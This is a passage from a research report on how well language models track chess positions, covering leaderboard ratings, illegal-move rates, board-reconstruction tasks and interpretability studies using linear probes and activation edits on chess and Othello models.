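They also removed the list of legal moves and again had two models play a random opponent. With draws counted as half a win, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. Each setting had only 30 games, so o4-mini's gain could easily be chance. Still, its result suggests that it could find legal moves without the list, at least well enough to beat a random player. Adding the earlier moves to the prompt raised Grok 3 Mini's score to 75.0% and barely changed o4-mini's.

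### Ratings of current models

The models in that study are now old. More recent ratings come from public leaderboards, which don't use the same scale. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) cites one called ChessBench, which on 27 October 2026 rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1745 Elo with XHigh reasoning and 1531 with High. ChessBench estimates ratings from game results, with some ratings fixed as reference points. Pricope describes it as a test of choosing moves from a supplied history. It is unclear from this description whether the models also see the current board or what happens after an illegal move, so the ratings alone are weak evidence of how well the models track the board.

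Another leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, has clearer rules. Before each move, a model receives the FEN, a text diagram, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. After an illegal move it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The ratings use Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also estimates uncertainty. Their reference points include a player that moves at random and several Maia engines, which are neural networks trained to play like people of a particular strength. These are some of the ratings from mid-November 2026:

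| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
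| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 487 | 373 to 600 | 59 | 96.1% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 107 | 19 to 196 | 201 | 91.0% |

Astra's rating at High is 465 points higher here than on ChessBench. On a single scale, a player with that advantage would score about 94% against the lower-rated player, so the two ratings must use different scales or reflect different playing strengths. The leaderboard converts Astra's 1996 to roughly 1763 on FIDE's scale. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Astra is also uncertain, because Gemini had played only 13 games.

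In the symmetry test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning, and in that mode they rank near the bottom of this table. The strongest models of late 2026 play far better and could get quite different results on mirrored and rotated boards.

### What illegal moves and ratings reveal

The cause of an illegal move is often unclear. In the pin from the start of this report, a white knight on c3 stands between a black bishop on b4 and the white king on e1. If a model tries to move a knight from d4, which is empty, it has the wrong board position. If it instead moves the knight from c3 to d5, it may have tracked every piece correctly but failed to account for the pin. Counting both moves only as illegal loses the more useful information about which error the model made.

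A model can play legal moves without having the whole board right. If it places Black's queen on d8 when the queen is actually on c7, nearly all of the moves it might consider for White would still be legal. Astra's 99.5% legal-move rate therefore doesn't mean that it had the board right 99.5% of the time. To measure that, researchers would have to ask it for the full position at several points in each game.

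Illegal moves also lower a model's rating, however good its judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning made an illegal first attempt on 9% of its moves. If its second attempts failed equally often, it would forfeit about 28% of 40-move games. The random player on the leaderboard has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Random moves seldom lead to checkmate, so most of those wins probably came from opponents' forfeits.

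Models near the top differ little in legality. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning and Gemini 4 Carbon are 0.1 percentage points apart in legality but about 800 points apart in rating, so the difference in strength must come mainly from how well they choose among legal moves. These models rarely break the rules in ordinary games when they are given the position. These results don't show whether they could do the same from the moves alone, or on the unfamiliar boards where Pleiss and colleagues found more illegal moves.

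### Working out how a position arose

Pricope's own test requires the solver to reconstruct moves that led to a given position, which is shown as a FEN and a picture. Seven of the 12 tasks require a complete legal game of an exact length that ends in the position. Four require only the last moves, which are the same in every legal game that reaches the position. The remaining task has two possible last moves, and the solver must give both.

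GPT-6 Astra attempted each task twice at the High setting without tools and twice with the ability to run code.

| Result | Without tools | With code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed attempts, all tasks | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Correct complete games | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Correct last moves | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Correct pairs of possible last moves | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Pricope chose the tasks partly because Astra had failed them, so these failure rates are too high to represent such problems in general. Astra failed 77 of 116 attempts (66%) without tools on the original 58 problems, which is a better estimate for this type of problem than the 92% on the final set. The comparison between the two columns is also unreliable, because the attempts without tools include those that Pricope used to pick out difficult problems. The attempts with code would probably have looked better even if code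 made no difference.

The wrong answers are more informative than the totals. One task asks for a game of exactly 45 single moves. With code, Astra twice produced a legal game that reached the right position in 47 moves. In one of these attempts, it claimed that 45 was impossible because a black pawn on g6 blocks a bishop's path from e8 to h5. But the bishop can pass through g6 before the pawn gets there. In another task, Astra ruled out a king move because the king would have started on an attacked square. But a king may start its turn in check, as long as it ends the turn out of check.

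In the first mistake, Astra failed to consider a different order of moves, and in the second, it misapplied a rule. Neither looks like a misread board. The 47-move games also show that Astra, or the code it wrote, tracked the board accurately from start to finish. The archive doesn't contain the output of that code, so it is unclear which did the tracking.

Pricope suggests that Astra fails because few worked explanations of such problems exist online, but did not measure how many were in its training data. Even if this is correct, it would mean that Astra lacks a familiar method of reasoning, not that it needs familiar pieces on familiar squares. The tasks also require long searches and proofs, so failing them is weak evidence against a robust encoding.

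### Why strong play is compatible with templates

A model rated around 2000 can't be repeating whole games. After the opening, almost every game reaches a position that nobody has recorded, and the model still has to find good moves. Strong play is therefore evidence against the model relying on large templates, such as complete remembered positions.

A model's rating in complete games is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on links between particular squares and good moves. Rated games start from the usual setup, and the opponents play more or less normal chess. Kings castle, usually towards the h-file, and pawns always start on the same squares. A model could use thousands of these links throughout the game, and we couldn't tell from its rating. The chess model that Mészáros and colleagues trained lost more than 200 rating points against engines when the pieces behind the pawns started in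 a different order, which suggests that part of its ordinary rating came from familiarity with the usual setup.

Complete games from a mirrored starting position would make a cleaner test. The mirrored game is the same as ordinary chess without castling, except for the names of the squares. If a model's rating were clearly lower in the mirrored game, the model would have to be using the usual squares.

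It is hard to tell from a model's rating how it plays. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, is rated above GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, even though it doesn't reason before it answers. Two chat versions of GPT-3.5 on the same leaderboard made a legal first attempt on only 75.6% and 47.8% of their moves. One possible explanation is that the Instruct model makes better use of the game record in the prompt because it continues a text instead of holding a conversation. If so, it should play much worse when the prompt contains only the FEN, even though the board is the same.

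## Reading the board from a model's activations

Unlike its rating, a model's activations might show whether it tracks the board or links familiar squares to good moves. In small models trained on chess games, a simple classifier can recover almost every piece from the activations, and erasing a piece from them changes the moves the model plays. However, this evidence comes from boards in the usual orientation, and no one appears to have run these tests for chess in a general language model.

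### How a linear probe works

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games. They learned only to predict the next character of PGN text and never received a board or the rules. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish 16 at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't repeating games from memory.

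Each layer of these models turns every character into a list of 512 numbers. A probe takes that list and predicts what stands on one square. There are 13 possible answers: the square is blank, or it holds one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. The probe for square i at layer l is

P(i, l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i, l))

A(l) is the list of 512 activations, and W(i, l) is a table of 512 × 13 weights. Multiplying them gives one score for each of the 13 answers. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If three answers scored 4, 1 and 0 and the other ten scored far lower, the three probabilities would be about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

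Karvonen ran 10,000 new games through each model and adjusted the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe gave high probabilities to the right answers. He then tested the probes on another 10,000 games.

The best probes correctly identified the contents of 99.1% of squares for the 8-layer model and 99.6% for the 16-layer model, the latter being about one wrong square in every four positions. On networks with random weights, the same method reached about 75%, partly because empty squares are easy to guess. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, while the 16-layer model did not reach a similar level until layer 12.

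A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot replay a game. The model must therefore have done most of the computation needed to update the board from the PGN.

Empty squares can still inflate a probe's accuracy. In one of the Lichess-trained models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, the probe was right on 97.0% of all squares, but on only 91.8% of those with an actual or predicted piece. This is less of a concern for Karvonen's results. He also reported F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted pieces that are correct with the share of actual pieces that the probe finds. These scores were at least 0.97 for every kind of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 in the untrained networks.

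### Erasing a piece

To find out whether the model uses this information, Karvonen edited the activations. The weights for an answer such as "my pawn on c2" form a list of 512 numbers, p, which he could add to the activations x or subtract from them:

x′ = x + αp

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value removes the piece.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted its representation from the activations, leaving the PGN text unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on a board without the piece.

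| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The edit appears to have done more than discourage the model from moving the erased piece, which alone could explain the rise from about 41% to over 90%. If that had been its only effect, nearly all of the model's moves would have stayed legal on the real board. For the 16-layer model, the gap between 92.0% and 85.4% means that at least 6.6% of the edited model's moves were legal *only* with the piece removed, compared with at most 0.1% without the edit. One such move, in Karvonen's example, moves a queen from d3 to c2 after the edit has erased the pawn on c2.

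Erasing one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output, and about 8% of the model's moves after the edits were still illegal on the altered board. Choosing the strength of the edit separately for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, but this is an upper limit because Karvonen searched for a strength that produced legal moves.

### Why Othello probes needed "mine" and "yours"

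The method comes from work on Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip enemy discs trapped between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called OthelloGPT on random legal games. Linear probes on its activations could not identify which discs were black or white. Non-linear probes, which have an extra layer, did much better. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), their error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

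An extra layer lets a probe do some of the computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, worked out the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar sceptical argument, that one can decode a board from tangled activations even if the model doesn't explicitly represent it.

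Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this by changing the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes then worked. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, obtained nearly the same results with their own model:

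| Labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 90.8% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

On an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes scored between 34% and 37%.

The labels matter because the players alternate. If a direction in the activations represents "mine", it means black on one turn and white on the next. A probe that computes a weighted sum of the activations cannot recover the colour from that direction, because it would have to reverse its reading depending on whose turn it is.

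Edits worked in Othello too. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the activations, the model made 0.10 errors per position in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' earlier edits had worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which rules out the possibility that the model was recalling complete positions from memory.

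### What a relative board does for a colour swap

Karvonen used the same labels in chess. If a chess model represents the board relative to the player to move, it has already done part of a colour swap. For example, if White is to move and has a knight on c3, then in the colour-swapped position Black is to move and has a knight on c6. Such a model represents both as "my knight", so it doesn't need a separate representation for each colour.

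Swapping the colours in a chess position also reflects the ranks, so a knight ends up on a different square. Othello has no forward direction, so swapping the colours and the turn leaves every disc in place, and the board labelled by "mine" and "yours" stays the same. In chess, those labels remove the difference in colour but not the difference in square, so a model gets the same benefit only if it also turns the board for Black, as Leela's input format probably does.

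The evidence for a relative board is also weaker in chess. Karvonen trained one group of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. Within each group, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes would have done just as well if the model had stored black and white. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* used fixed colours for both players' turns, and its probes still reached the 97.0% mentioned above. Absolute colour therefore seems much easier to read in chess than in Othello, perhaps because each player's pieces tend to stay on their own side of the board. A fair comparison would train a single group of probes on both players' turns, once with "mine" and "yours" as labels and once with black and white.

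These results don't imply that the representation stays the same when the board is mirrored or rotated. The probes have separate weights for each square, and nothing ties the weights for c3 to those for f3. A model could encode a knight in 64 unrelated ways, one per square, and probes could still read the board perfectly. The model could also use those codes in templates that work on c3 but fail on f3. The results from these small PGN models don't explain why the better general models in Hu and colleagues' study passed about three-quarters of colour-swap pairs, since those models read FEN and may represent the board quite differently.

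*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses a newer kind of probe, which treats a disc's square and colour in OthelloGPT as separate concepts that the model combines. In this scheme, "mine" has one code, which the model can attach to the code for any square. This would fit a robust encoding much better than 64 unrelated codes would. But the finding is only about Othello, and the model may not use a shared code for ownership in the same way on every square.

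### Features tied to squares and features that are not

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into parts without labels. It is a second network that learns a long list of *features*, each with its own direction d, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The number f₁ measures how active the first feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so most of the f values are zero.

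In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two models, a chess model and OthelloGPT. Many features reflected only the surface of the text, such as the presence of a particular token, but others matched facts about the board. One chess feature detected a knight on f3 belonging to the player to move. Two others detected patterns anywhere on the board. One of these responded to a rook threatening a queen, and the other to moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin.

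The knight feature is tied to a coordinate, as any record of the knight's position must be. The rook and pin features would have no obvious use in a model that relied only on named squares, so they suggest that the model also represents relations between pieces.

They don't show that it does so for every pin. The researchers looked for features that were right at least 95% of the time when active, but such a feature may be inactive for many pins. One could check whether the features that respond to the pin at the start of this report also respond to its mirror image.

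Sparse autoencoders can also miss information that a model's activations contain. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a research report on OthelloGPT titled "Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features". Linear probes had recovered nearly the whole board from the same model.

### Information that the model may not use

The edits in chess and Othello are the best reply to the objection that a model might contain a board without using it, but the objection is correct in some cases. Hazineh and colleagues found a readable board in a one-layer Othello model, but editing it did not affect the model's choice of moves. With eight layers, edits changed the model's moves mainly when made in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where probes read the board almost perfectly.

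*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* concludes that the board position probes read from the activations has no causal role in most of its 24 chess models. The models are 12-layer networks trained on lists of moves, some from real games and some from random ones. In one test, Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent choose legal moves that made the probe misread the board as badly as possible, but this was not an effective way to make the models break the rules. In another, they trained models to predict the board and the next move together. The probes became almost perfect on the larger datasets, but the models followed the rules hardly any better.

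They also compared gradients, which give the small change in the activations that would most reduce an error. The changes that would improve the probe's answer were nearly perpendicular to those that would improve the predicted move, which suggests that the two depend on different parts of the activations.

However, Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. By then, a model may already have used the board to choose its move, so changing the board there would come too late to affect the move. Karvonen's edits to single layers of his 8-layer model fit this explanation. After edits to the best layer, 85.5% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% after edits to the last layer and 41.0% without any edit. A model that did use its board could therefore produce Balogh and Jelasity's result, so their gradient test needs to be repeated in the middle layers.

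One of their findings doesn't depend on the choice of layer in the same way. When the opponent that targeted the probe forced the Lichess-trained model into an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the probe's board about 81% of the time, so the activations contained enough information to reject most of these moves. The errors forced by all the opponents were also often ones the model could make with a correct board, such as choosing a piece that cannot legally move. This points more to a failure to apply the rules, or to information that arrived too late to help, than to a failure to track the pieces.

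### Local rules that imitate a board

A model might also get its moves from many small rules, without using a complete representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence of this in a model trained on Othello. They compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were readable with the earliest at which the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end.

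A shortcut could explain this, because late in an Othello game few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. A rule such as "this square is empty and has an enemy disc next to it" is then often enough to find a legal move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, argued more generally that the model's representation of the game is fragmented.

When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on late positions, however, the model averaged only 0.11 errors per position. They concluded that the model probably has several mechanisms, one of which uses the board.

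In chess, a set of local rules could be hard to distinguish from coordinate templates. The rule "if an enemy bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, don't move the knight on c3" reflects the board correctly but is still tied to named squares. Both the probe and the piece-erasing edit would succeed on a model that had thousands of such rules. Correct play on unusual boards, for which the training games supplied no suitable rule, would be evidence that a model isn't relying on such rules.

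### Legal next moves without a coherent board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that neither legal moves nor accurate probes are enough to show that a model encodes the board. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

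Their first test, *compression*, uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. In chess, `1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Nc3 Nc6` and `1. Nc3 Nc6 2. Nf3 Nf6` produce identical boards, so the same continuations are legal after both. A model fails if it accepts a continuation after one sequence but not the other. The second test, *distinction*, measures whether a model distinguishes different states by the continuations each allows.

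They did not test chess, but their results on Manhattan taxi routes show how far these measures can diverge. A model trained on shortest routes gave legal next turns almost 100% of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection in 91% of cases, but the model's compression score was only 10%. When the researchers replaced 1% of the model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% lowered it to 8%.

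Two Othello models gave opposite results:

| Measure | Trained on championship games | Trained on synthetic games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | 0% | 98% |
| Distinction (recall) | 27% | 100% |
| Valid games, no replaced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 66% | 99% |
| Valid games, 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

So a language model can learn a coherent board, but it can also look competent without one. The championship model may have failed partly because it had too little training data. Karvonen says it was trained on 132,921 games, less than a hundredth of the number his chess models received.

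The compression test is also very strict for a model that imitates good players. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as rejected if its probability was 1% or less, and one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations gave a score of zero. A model might represent a move as legal but give it a very low probability. It might also reasonably predict different moves after two move sequences that reach the same board, since the sequence is evidence about who is playing. The replaced moves provide better evidence, because an illegal reply is wrong however unlikely the position was.

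Balogh and Jelasity ran a harsher version of that test in chess. Their opponent used the model's probabilities to choose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. On ordinary test games, the Lichess-trained model had made legal moves 99.85% of the time. Against this opponent, starting from the openings of real games, it made an illegal move or wrongly ended the game in about 39% of games. When play started after 20 random single moves, it failed in 67% of games, and after 60, in 86%. The opponent's skill at finding errors inflates these rates but not the increase between them, which suggests that the model follows the rules less reliably as positions become less familiar.

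### Play after random openings

Karvonen's models also did much worse after random openings, but he found a cause other than the board. Each model played Stockfish at its weakest setting, in 5,000 games from the normal starting position and 5,000 that began after 20 random moves. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

| Model | Normal start | Random opening | Random opening, with added "skill" |
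| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

The last column shows the results of another edit. Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak players, and added the difference to the activations during play. The edit recovered about half of what each model had lost. From the normal start, it added only 3 to 5 points.

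A model trained to continue games has to predict what the players in that game will do next, and 20 random opening moves look like beginners' play. A probe for playing strength classified 99.4% of the games that began this way as low-skill. The models had apparently been imitating weak players, at least in part, when they could have played better.

A loss of strength on unfamiliar boards therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has lost track of the pieces or lacks a suitable template. The same effect might lower the scores of general models on random positions, although a prompt that asks for the best move should reduce it. The effect explains illegal moves less well, because Lichess does not let even weak players make them. The remaining half of the loss could come from misread boards, poorer judgement or an edit that was too crude. Karvonen reported the results of these games but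 not how accurate the board probes were in them.

### What is missing for general models

Small models trained only on chess are an uncertain guide to general ones. Recent research comes close to filling this gap without doing so:

- *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extends the Othello experiments to larger families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but after training them on Othello games.
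- *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks on 10 million games to give the full board after every move. This tests which designs can learn to track the board when training supplies the answer, not whether a model learns it from ordinary text.
- *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) looks inside Llama-3.1-70B on 20 puzzles. The correct move became less improbable from the first layer to the last, but often wasn't the model's first choice. The analysis follows the move and does not look for the board.
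- *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examines models that reason about chess by feeding their activations back in as input instead of writing words. The activations were about 99% similar from one board to the next, as if the model used a fixed pattern. But the models had never learned to accept their own activations as input, and the researchers warn that this may have affected the result.

No published study appears to have trained a 64-square chess probe on a general open-weight model, or used one to compare ordinary boards with mirrored ones. So nobody knows whether the board can be read from such a model's activations when it evaluates a FEN.

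### Testing a probe on transformed boards

The most direct test is to train probes on ordinary positions and apply them, without retraining, to mirrored and rotated ones. Researchers would give an open-weight model a FEN, ask for an evaluation, and record the activations just before it answers. The mirrored positions would have no castling rights, and the rotated ones would have neither castling rights nor pawns. An untrained network would provide the baseline. This baseline matters more for FEN than for PGN because a FEN already states where every piece is, and even random weights may preserve some of that information.

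A failure to transfer could come from the probe rather than the model. In ordinary games, a black king almost never stands on d1, so the probe for d1 has hardly any examples of one to learn from. Rotating the board moves a black king from e8 to d1, and the probe may miss it even if the model represents it perfectly. The training positions should therefore include endgames in which the kings have moved far from their starting squares. Researchers should also train a second set of probes on transformed boards, to check whether the model encodes the information in another form. They should measure accuracy only on squares that are occupied or that the probe predicts are occupied.

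The next step is to compare the probe's errors with the model's evaluations of the same boards.

| Ordinary probe on transformed boards | Model's evaluations | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Consistent and accurate | A robust encoding, if edits confirm that the model uses it |
| Accurate | Inconsistent | The model encodes the board but doesn't use it, or its judgement depends on familiar squares |
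| Inaccurate, but the second set of probes is accurate | Inconsistent | The model encodes unusual boards in a different way, which its judgement may not handle |
| Inaccurate, and so is the second set | Inconsistent | The model probably misreads the board |
| Inaccurate | Consistent | The answers depend on something simpler, such as material, or the probe reads the wrong layer or token |

Averages could hide the connection, so the comparison should also cover individual positions. If a model rejected a rotated board because of a second white king on e1, and the probe also found a king there, the two errors would almost certainly have the same source. If the probe found only the real king, the model's error would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the list of faults in the prompt.

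Karvonen's edits erased only pieces that the model was about to move. The edits in the first row should also erase pieces that limit how another piece can move, which is a harder test. In the position with the knight pinned on c3, erasing the black bishop on b4 from the activations should make the model more likely to move the knight. On the mirrored board, erasing the bishop on g4 should do the same for the knight on f3. If the first edit worked and the second didn't, even though the probe found both bishops, the model would be encoding the mirrored board correctly but applying a rule that it had learned only for the usual squares.
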